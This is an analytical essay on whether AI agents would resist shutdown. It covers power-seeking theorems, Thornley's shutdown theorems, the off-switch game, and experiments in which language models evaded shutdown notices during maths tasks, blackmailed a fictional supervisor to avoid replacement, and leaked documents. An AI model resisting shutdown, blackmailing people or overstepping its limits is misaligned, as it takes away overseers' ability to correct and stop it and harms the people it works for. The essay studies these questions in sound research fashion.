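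The discount factor γ matters because the robot can switch off at once, while reaching any room takes one step longer. The robot therefore compares the reward for being off with γ times the highest reward in any room.

| Discount rate | Arrangements in which switching off is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 of 24 |
| 0.6 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.4 | 18 of 24 |
| 0.2 | 24 of 24 |

A very impatient robot always switches off, because nothing in the rooms is worth the wait. Turner and colleagues prove a theorem that holds at every discount rate, but it applies only if the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. The robot's choice doesn't meet this condition, since no room is as close as the off state. Their main result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about long-run average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. For any given state, such an agent does best under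 most reward functions not to stay there forever, provided it could settle in others. It might still pause in the middle of a room, but it can't leave the off state once it enters, so it usually does best to avoid that state.

The result isn't true by definition, because the action that gives an agent more power isn't always the one more likely to be optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent that goes north can settle in any of three places, while one that goes north-east can settle in only two of them. North gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But two times in three, the agent's favourite place is one it can reach either way, and north-east is the shorter route. So north-east is optimal twice as often as north.

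### A prediction that doesn't mention reasons

Under a transmission principle, the robot's reason to be in the kitchen would give it a reason to stay on, since it can't get to the kitchen otherwise. The principle leaves open how strong that reason is and whether the robot will act on it. Turner and colleagues' proof compares the values of policies and doesn't mention reasons. Those values already include everything the reward function counts for or against each policy. If the kitchen scores 3 and being off scores 4, the optimal policy is to switch off, though a defender of Weak Necessity could still say that the robot has some reason to stay on.

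The proof therefore doesn't depend on whether a goal can create a reason, or on how reasons pass to means. It replaces steps 1, 3 and 4 of the argument with the assumption that the agent behaves optimally for some reward function. This is a strong assumption. Professor Procrastinate has a reason to write his review but probably won't write it, so a theorem about optimal behaviour would be a poor guide to what he will do.

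### Resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already modeled resources directly. Their model has several regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's state. The agent can use resources from one region to improve another. A "cheap lunch" is a way of gathering resources that returns everything it uses and yields more besides, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

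They proved that an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will exploit it whenever a "cheap lunch" there would let it do better elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still exploit it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. Agents in this model trade with others only while trade brings in more than force would.

In their simplest illustration, an agent can destroy an ordered bit in one region to get a unit of energy, then spend that unit to create an ordered bit in another. Suppose it values ordered bits at 1 each in the region where people live and at 3 each in the other region. It loses 1 and gains 3 for every bit it moves out of the human region, so it will strip that region of its ordered bits.

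Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are "not mathematically difficult" and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems follow mostly from the definition of a cheap lunch, which is a pursuit of resources that succeeds and gains at least as much as it uses. This definition rules out the cases that made Sharadin's distinction between having resources and pursuing them matter, in which the pursuit fails or uses up too many resources.

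Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that an agent indifferent to people would unsurprisingly treat them badly, just as he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He adds that designers would presumably choose the values in the model, and could give the human region a high one. The agent would then direct resources towards people. This is a fair reply to the theorems, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that an agent that values the human region highly will still fill it with as many ordered bits as it can, whether or not the people there want them, so a high value protects people only if it attaches to something they care about.

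### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. An agent's decision procedure is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead the agent to one kind of outcome, rearranging those settings would lead it to another kind.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and a player that picks the best outcome survives in four of them. A player that picks an outcome at random also survives two times in three. A player that runs into the ghost whatever the utilities are isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

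Turner and Tadepalli also made "most" more precise. If every setting that leads to shutdown has *n* rearrangements that avoid it, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then the settings that avoid shutdown outnumber the others by at least *n* to 1. The earlier paper's general result guaranteed only a ratio of at least 1 to 1. For the robot in the hall, *n* is 3, so at least three in four settings avoid shutdown.

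The count depends on what we shuffle. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If we shuffle rewards over the five moves, climbing down is best in only one arrangement in five. If we shuffle them over the situations the player could end up in, climbing down is best in most arrangements, because nearly all those situations require the player to be alive. Gallow's model had the same problem in the example of the key and the stone, where the result changed with the details that the agent could care about. The second way of counting is more natural for agents that care about results, but the theorem doesn't establish that an agent is of this kind, so we have to assume it.

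They also argue that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. One learning algorithm, DQN, couldn't get out of the game's first room under any reward function they considered. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explored much better, and they expect that changing its rewards could send it to many different places. From this they speculate that sufficiently good training would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. Capable agents may be steerable towards more outcomes, but developers don't choose those settings at random.

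### Agents after training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take account of training. They define training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fitted the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

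Suppose a trained agent is in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on, and it can't return to any state it saw in training. Its past behaviour doesn't limit how it values the new states, so shuffling their rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another. If there are *n* new states that the agent could keep returning to, and it is patient enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the shuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown, as in the two-door example.

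The simplifying assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list include that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones. They also assume that the shutdown state never came up in training. If developers had often switched the coffee robot off during training and rewarded it for letting them, the theorem would not apply as it stands.

The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to accept, and the CoinRun result is evidence against it. Nearly all the reward functions that fit the agent's training would assign arbitrary rewards in levels where the coin has been moved. The agent could have done almost anything in those levels and still been optimal for one of these functions, but it ran to the end of the level, as it always had. Its goal was wrong but closely related to its training, like the goal of the agent that hoarded keys.

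### From options to power over people

Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues don't prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim about disempowering humanity that he thinks the argument for catastrophe requires. Their theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could keep its options open without acquiring resources, and it could acquire resources without disempowering anyone. Thorstad also points out that, on their definition, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve a range of goals, even if its actual goal is to save the whales.

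Turner and colleagues had conceded much of this. They conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents. They also write that their results do not "prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power. Yet they claim that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This prediction about agents follows from a count of reward functions only if the agents' reward functions are distributed roughly as the count assumes.

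### Which goals training produces

Thorstad's other main objection, which concerns this last step, is that an agent acts on its actual values and not on shuffled versions of them. The shuffled versions would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead. He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

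We can be confident about the man in the example because we know a lot about how people turn out, but we know much less about new AI systems. Thorstad's comparison assumes that an AI system's training would work reasonably well, and the two sides disagree partly about that. Still, ignorance about training isn't evidence that every arrangement is equally likely. Turner and colleagues raised this themselves, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

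Turner has since become one of the strongest critics of this use of his work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) says he "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", and in a footnote he calls the subject of both his papers "irrelevant counting arguments". He gives two reasons.

One is that he had treated the reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants. In modern training methods, he writes, the reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the system, and nothing guarantees that the system will come to pursue reward. A later version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* states in a footnote that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. According to the footnote, this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, but not in others.

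The other is that counting possibilities is a bad way to predict what training produces. Turner quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from a sample of sums. Almost every function that fits the sample gives wrong answers for most other sums, so a count would predict that the network would fail on new sums, but such networks do learn to add. Turner is directly criticizing a different argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that hide their real aims, but he extends the criticism to his own theorems in a footnote.

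The addition example shows that a count can be badly wrong, so a claim about "most trained agents" can't be inferred directly from one about "most reward functions". It doesn't show that training will produce agents that accept shutdown. Turner says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy, and he still worries about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large-scale projects. When a commenter asked about training systems for a very long time on the outcomes of their actions, until they learned to pursue goals in many circumstances, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, writing that if "you train for agency, you might well get agency".

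## Theorems about agents that can be shut down

Counting reward functions reveals little about which goals training produces. Another group of theorems takes an agent's preferences as given and concerns what the agent would then do about a shutdown button. They grew out of work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 posed the problem of building a "corrigible" agent. In Thorstad's summary of their conditions, a corrigible agent:

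- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works with a narrower version in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The shutdown problem concerns useful agents that know about the button and can interfere with it. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero poses no difficulty, because it doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them.

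### A button the agent can influence

In Thornley's setting, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Its choice changes only the chance of a press. Interfering costs nothing and makes no difference to what happens after a press or without one. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
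- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to happen and to choose next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, if everything else is the same.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
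- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers what it expects without a press of the shutdown button to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause the press. The theorem doesn't require numerical values, but as an illustration, suppose the agent values its preferred prospect at 10 and the other at 6.

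| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value if it prefers to continue | Expected value if it prefers to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Leave alone | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Cause | 90% | 6.4 | 9.6 |

A coffee robot with no replacement would try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button, but one with a better replacement available would press the button itself, so the theorem is not specifically about survival.

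Even a tiny preference is enough to make the agent interfere, because the agent gives up nothing by interfering and the third assumption rules out any dislike of it. The setting therefore already includes much of step 4 of the convergence argument, that the reason to stay on prevails.

Thornley uses the theorem to look for solutions, since an agent that leaves the button alone despite having a preference must violate at least one assumption. An agent that can't think one step ahead would be of little use, and one that doesn't want better chances of what it prefers would hardly act sensibly. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a term to an agent's utility function that varies to keep the agent indifferent to a press, which would violate the first assumption. Thornley sees some promise in this but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways these agents fail to be safely shutdownable.

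### Why useful agents would often care

The theorem would matter little if agents rarely had a preference about the button. Thornley argues that useful agents often would have one, and gives the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. Suppose it can have a short life or a long one and discover between zero and five facts in either. To do its job, it must prefer more facts to fewer in lives of equal length.

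There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, then it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with four, it must prefer a long life with five facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with three facts. So whether it tries to prevent or cause a press depends on how productive it expects the rest of its life to be.

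In practice, interfering with shutdown takes time and energy, which might deter an agent. Thornley answers that an agent patient enough to be useful would often interfere anyway. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between being shut down tomorrow and having one more day in which it discovers nothing. If its preferences are transitive, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow. More patient agents would give up more. An impatient agent would be easier to shut down, but also less useful for long tasks.

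### Preferences that don't rank long lives against short ones

The argument about facts fails if the agent's preferences are incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition it calls POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent might want as many paperclips as possible in a life of a given length, but have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips each contains.

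An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with the chips to mint without. If this person were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would have to prefer mint with the chips to pistachio. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

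Thornley argues that the agent wouldn't choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, although that definition might suggest it would. He says a competent agent won't treat any length of life as impossible, so both options give it some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one. In his example, the agent loses one paperclip by resisting shutdown but makes a longer life more likely.

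| Action | Short life | Long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST compares the two short lives with each other, and likewise the two long lives. Allowing shutdown is better in both comparisons, so the agent allows it.

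Thornley's proof also needs the principle that an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. He calls this neutrality and illustrates it with an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your free flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

The result covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up. If disabling the off-switch helped the agent make more paperclips however long it ran, a neutral agent would disable it. Neutrality doesn't rule out creating other agents either. In online discussion of the proposal, one defender conceded that a neutral agent would create helpers if that seemed useful enough however long it ran, but added that it wouldn't give up anything more to hide them in order to avoid being shut down, so people would probably notice.

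Another worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences would complete them to avoid exploitation. Someone with no preference between pistachio ice cream and either mint chocolate chip or plain mint might swap mint chocolate chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past choices affect present ones, but Thornley needs only an agent that can do it.

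### What neutrality costs

Thorstad accepts that this proposal might reduce resistance to shutdown, but argues that it would reduce performance too much. He compares a neutral agent with someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely, and a neutral agent similarly ignores the benefits of a longer life.

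His example is a grid on which an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. Suppose it can collect one coin before shutdown, or two if it presses the button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If pressing the button let it collect 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press it only half the time and average 50.5.

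Thornley had already considered a similar objection, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Whether your windscreen is left intact or smashed, you will wish you had kept the money, but you should pay because paying makes an intact windscreen more likely. Thornley points out that this is true only because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but its users may well prefer the longer life with 100 coins.

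It is easy to overstate part of what an agent loses by being neutral about when it is shut down, because the coin game is deterministic and the agent chooses at random only when it can determine for certain how long it will run. When every option leaves some chance of each length, Thornley expects a neutral agent to act as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down. It would still work hard, and would make long-term plans to the extent that it expected to be running. But it would lose whatever it could have gained by working to keep itself running. That may be very little for a coffee robot whose operators keep it charged, but it could be most of the value of a machine that has to maintain itself far from any people.

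In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train neutrality by giving agents less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. On new grids, these agents collected 11% or 17% more of the value available for the length they chose than agents trained with ordinary rewards, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected score would be closer to the ordinary idea of usefulness, but they don't use it because an agent would have to prefer longer trajectories to score well.

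They also asked four language models whether they would do lower-quality work to make a later shutdown more likely. In one prompt, this would raise the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50 out of 10 but lower the score at each possible shutdown time. A neutral agent should decline, giving up 0.4 points of expected score. After the new training, the models still accepted such offers in 66% to 93% of their answers, compared with 86% to 98% after ordinary training. So the training moved the models towards neutrality but made none of them neutral, and most of what Thorstad regards as the drawback had not yet appeared.

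### Agents that want to shut down

In a 2025 paper that Cullen and colleagues summarise, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and making it do useful work as a means to that end. Conitzer also proposes making shutdown an AI system's primary goal.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which every state except shutdown has a negative reward. Such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down at the first opportunity. Goldstein and Robinson's proposal therefore depends on making the work necessary for shutdown. If the agent's operators will switch it off only after it delivers the coffee, it has a reason to deliver the coffee, but also to look for a quicker way to get shut down, and it might break something to alarm them into pressing the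 button.

An agent that tries to get its shutdown button pressed fails Thornley's definition. Thorstad drops the requirement that agents not do this, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. That seems right in such cases, but an agent that frightens people into switching it off could still do considerable damage.

### Stopping when asked

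Thorstad also disputes how much Thornley's theorem shows about the risk from AI. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk. The dog prefers eating it to leaving it alone, but when Thorstad asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. An artificial agent could likewise prefer to continue if nobody asks it to stop, and prefer to stop if somebody does.

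To represent this, Thorstad adds a stage to Thornley's setting in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before the agent acts. A request can affect the agent in two ways:

- *It changes what the agent expects.* The request suggests that continuing could lead to something very bad, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. All six assumptions can still hold. The theorem then implies that the agent will press the button itself.
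- *It changes what resisting would mean.* An agent that cares about people's wishes may dislike preventing a press after someone has asked it to shut down. This denies Thornley's third assumption, that the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button.

Thornley had considered training agents to dislike manipulating the shutdown button, but doubted that this would provide enough assurance. An agent punished for blocking people's access to the button might learn to avoid only that. It could still mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or ask another agent to intervene. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity, as with the coffee robot that cared only a little about leaving its switch alone.

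Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. He is right that an agent can fall well short of doing everything we want without being that dangerous. Thornley's doubts still matter to anyone who needs assurance about a particular agent, because Thornley asks how we could know that its concern for our wishes is general enough and strong enough.

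The dog example also overlooks the incentive to prevent requests. Suppose an agent values continuing without a request at 10, stopping after a request at 6, and continuing after a request at 4. It will stop when asked, but it can gain by making a request less likely, for instance by hiding its mistakes, just as a dog can learn to eat things where its owner won't see. Thorstad's own definition of the shutdown problem rules out preventing requests, so an agent with these preferences doesn't solve it. The agent must also care about how it avoids requests, or regard them as information worth having.

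### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the idea of requests as information in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without permission has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. A reliable human allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot has a reason to keep its off-switch working because the human will use it only when the action is bad.

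If the human makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2. Deferring is then worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2, which is still better than the alternatives. If the human is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the robot should switch itself off. At that error rate the human's choice is no better than a coin toss, so deferring is worth the average of acting and switching off, and can't be better than both.

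In this example, disabling the switch is never the robot's best option, because acting without permission has a poor expected payoff. Suppose instead that the robot is 90% confident that the action is worth +10.

| How often the human is wrong | Value of deferring for the robot that is 60% confident | What it does | Value of deferring for the robot that is 90% confident | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
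| Never | 6 | Defers | 9 | Defers |
| A fifth of the time | 3.2 | Defers | 6.8 | Acts without permission |
| Half the time | −1 | Switches itself off | 3.5 | Acts without permission |

The more confident robot expects a value of 7 from acting without permission, so it bypasses a human who is wrong a fifth of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this can be appropriate, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch.

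Their model of human error assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and covers any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error. In every case, five statistics determine what the robot will do.

### When the robot doesn't defer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that deference depends on strong assumptions even when the robot wants only what the human wants. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 on average if Alice's answer is always accurate, because Rob then doesn't book in the one case in ten in which she wouldn't want the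 hotel.

Asking therefore gains only half a point. Alice's answer might mislead Rob because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because he mishears her. If this happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth shows that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, as long as Rob is confident enough.

Asking is risky for Rob because he must do as Alice says. If her answers were misleading 2% of the time and he could hear them and then decide for himself, listening would be worth 40, the same as booking at once, because he would book no matter what she said. An agent can therefore value information about our wishes and still not let us overrule it.

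Some agents might not value the information either. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, that an agent never expects free information to make its decision worse on average. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Updating correctly is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should not be certain that it will do so.

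Neth concludes that developers would have to worry about the robot's initial beliefs, although the off-switch game was supposed to spare them from specifying exactly what people want. But his hotel example makes deference look especially fragile because Rob has so little to lose by booking. Suppose a robot is 99% confident that an action is worth +10, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth −500. The expected value of acting is +4.9, yet the robot still does better by deferring unless the human is wrong more than about a third of the time. High stakes make deference more robust if the robot recognises them. This supports Thorstad's suggestion that an emphatic warning would change an agent's mind, but only if the agent already thinks the disaster is possible and trusts the person giving the warning.

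In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the robot and the human different information. They found that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to avoid shutdown. Suppose a robot can see that a fire alarm is false but can't tell the human, who would reasonably switch the robot off. Ignoring the switch would then be better for the human too. They also found that more communication never lowers the expected payoff, though it doesn't always make the robot more deferential.

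### Whether resistance follows from having a goal

Robots with the goal of delivering coffee can respond very differently when someone reaches for the off switch. A robot that only maximises its chance of delivery resists if staying on would help and nothing counts against resisting. A neutral robot with the same aim won't sacrifice anything to resist. A robot that wants coffee delivered only if people still want it may treat the attempt to switch it off as a sign that they don't. A robot that cares enough about obeying requests will stop even though it expects to deliver less coffee.

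So resistance to shutdown follows from having a goal only if staying on would serve that goal and some further assumptions hold: the agent compares long lives with short ones, it has no strong enough objection to interfering, and the attempt to switch it off doesn't change its mind. Defenders of the convergence argument can say that these assumptions are natural for a machine that maximises a fixed utility function, and Omohundro's chess robot satisfies all of them. But they concern the rest of the agent's preferences and beliefs, which developers can try to change without changing its task.

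*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a broader game in which an AI assists a human, and proposes making several such changes together. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so no amount of coffee could justify ignoring a request to stop. This would help an agent whose aversion to ignoring the request is too weak, but the agent would still have to recognise that using a misleading argument or a decoy button counts as ignoring it.

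## Experiments on shutdown and goal-seeking in language models

The theorems show what an agent with certain preferences would do about a shutdown, but not which preferences real AI systems have. Since 2025, researchers have looked for evidence of these preferences by giving language models a task and then threatening to interrupt it.

A model that resists shutdown in a test supports the instrumental convergence argument only if it resists because its task requires it to keep running. The same behaviour could have other causes. The instructions may conflict without making clear which takes priority. The model may be imitating the many stories in its training text about machines that resist being shut down. Or training may have rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that the model continues by default. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one feature of the test at a time.

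| Explanation | Change that should reduce resistance |
|---|---|
| The task requires the model to keep running | Shut the model down after it finishes, or let another system finish the task |
| The instructions are unclear | Say which instruction takes priority |
| The model is imitating stories | Remove dramatic details, such as a plot to replace it |
| Training has left a habit of persisting | Train the model differently and repeat the test |

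Telling a model which instruction takes priority reveals less about why it resists shutdown than it seems to. A model that resists in order to finish its task might also stop when clearly told to, if it cares more about obeying than about the task.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The best-known experiment, first posted in 2025, is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape human control. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that fetching the next problem would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

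The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

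Thorstad finds the high starting rates unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. But the convergence argument predicts exactly this behavior, since the models had a goal, couldn't achieve it once switched off, and had no instructions that counted against carrying on. The later rates are relevant to step 4, which concerns whether the reason to finish prevails over other reasons. A simple instruction outweighed that reason in GPT-5, while Grok 4 needed a very emphatic one.

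Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined Palisade's early results in July 2025. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model accepted the shutdown at once, which was a stricter measure than Palisade's.

| Instructions and timing | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
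|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance mention of shutdown, which comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The explanation of how to comply mattered because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

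Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. Their results count against survival as a final goal, since the threat of replacement made no difference, but they fit survival as an instrumental goal rather well. Once a model has submitted its answers, its task gives it no further reason to keep running, so the convergence argument also predicts full compliance at that point.

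A Palisade researcher replied online that the two groups agreed more than people thought. Palisade had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and both groups believed that the models resisted largely to finish the task. The researcher added that giving shutdown priority had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested, and that with enough searching one can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. Palisade, by contrast, had found the resistance on roughly its second attempt.

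Palisade Research later suggested that current training methods produce models that "go hard" at tasks. This is close to the explanation from habit. A model that infers it must stay on to finish a task and a model that has learned never to leave a task unfinished would behave alike in the maths test. They should behave differently if another system were ready to solve the remaining problems, because only the model acting from habit would then tend to resist shutdown.

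The test was also somewhat artificial, and the models' written reasoning sometimes reflected this. In 33% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. The figure was 89% among the smaller number of failures after a warning. One of the DeepMind authors compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game, an announcement most players would take for the next puzzle.

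The same author distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because of the task it has just received, from a general form, in which training has made it protect itself whatever its task. On this view, the maths test is evidence only for the narrow form, which is less worrying because developers can tell the model that shutdown takes priority. A critic answered that the narrow form is the original worry, because a system that concludes for each new goal that it should stay on will keep resisting shutdown even without a lasting desire to survive.

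The critic is right that Bostrom's thesis doesn't require agents to value survival for its own sake. The practical disagreement is about how reliably an instruction can override the reasoning. Results from the maths test were mixed, because the instruction that worked on GPT-5 had little effect on Grok 4.

### Blackmail and leaks at a fictional company

In a test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the model itself faced a more direct threat. In the version that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In May 2025, Quartz reported Anthropic's explanation that the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. The scenario was thus designed to make blackmail a necessary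 means to survival, and it resembles a thriller in that a secret is planted where the main character will find it.

Lynch and colleagues then varied the scenario to separate the threat of replacement from a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. When there was a conflict of goals but no threat, all sixteen models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, reports rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for GPT-4o to 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models. So a model can break rules to pursue an assigned goal even when it isn't threatened with replacement.

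The opposite condition is harder to explain with the convergence argument. Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would have exactly the same goals and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Like a coffee robot with a better replacement, they had no instrumental reason to stay on. Some wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's goals, a doubt that would restore an instrumental reason. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented an ethical rule that permitted it. Lynch and colleagues suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

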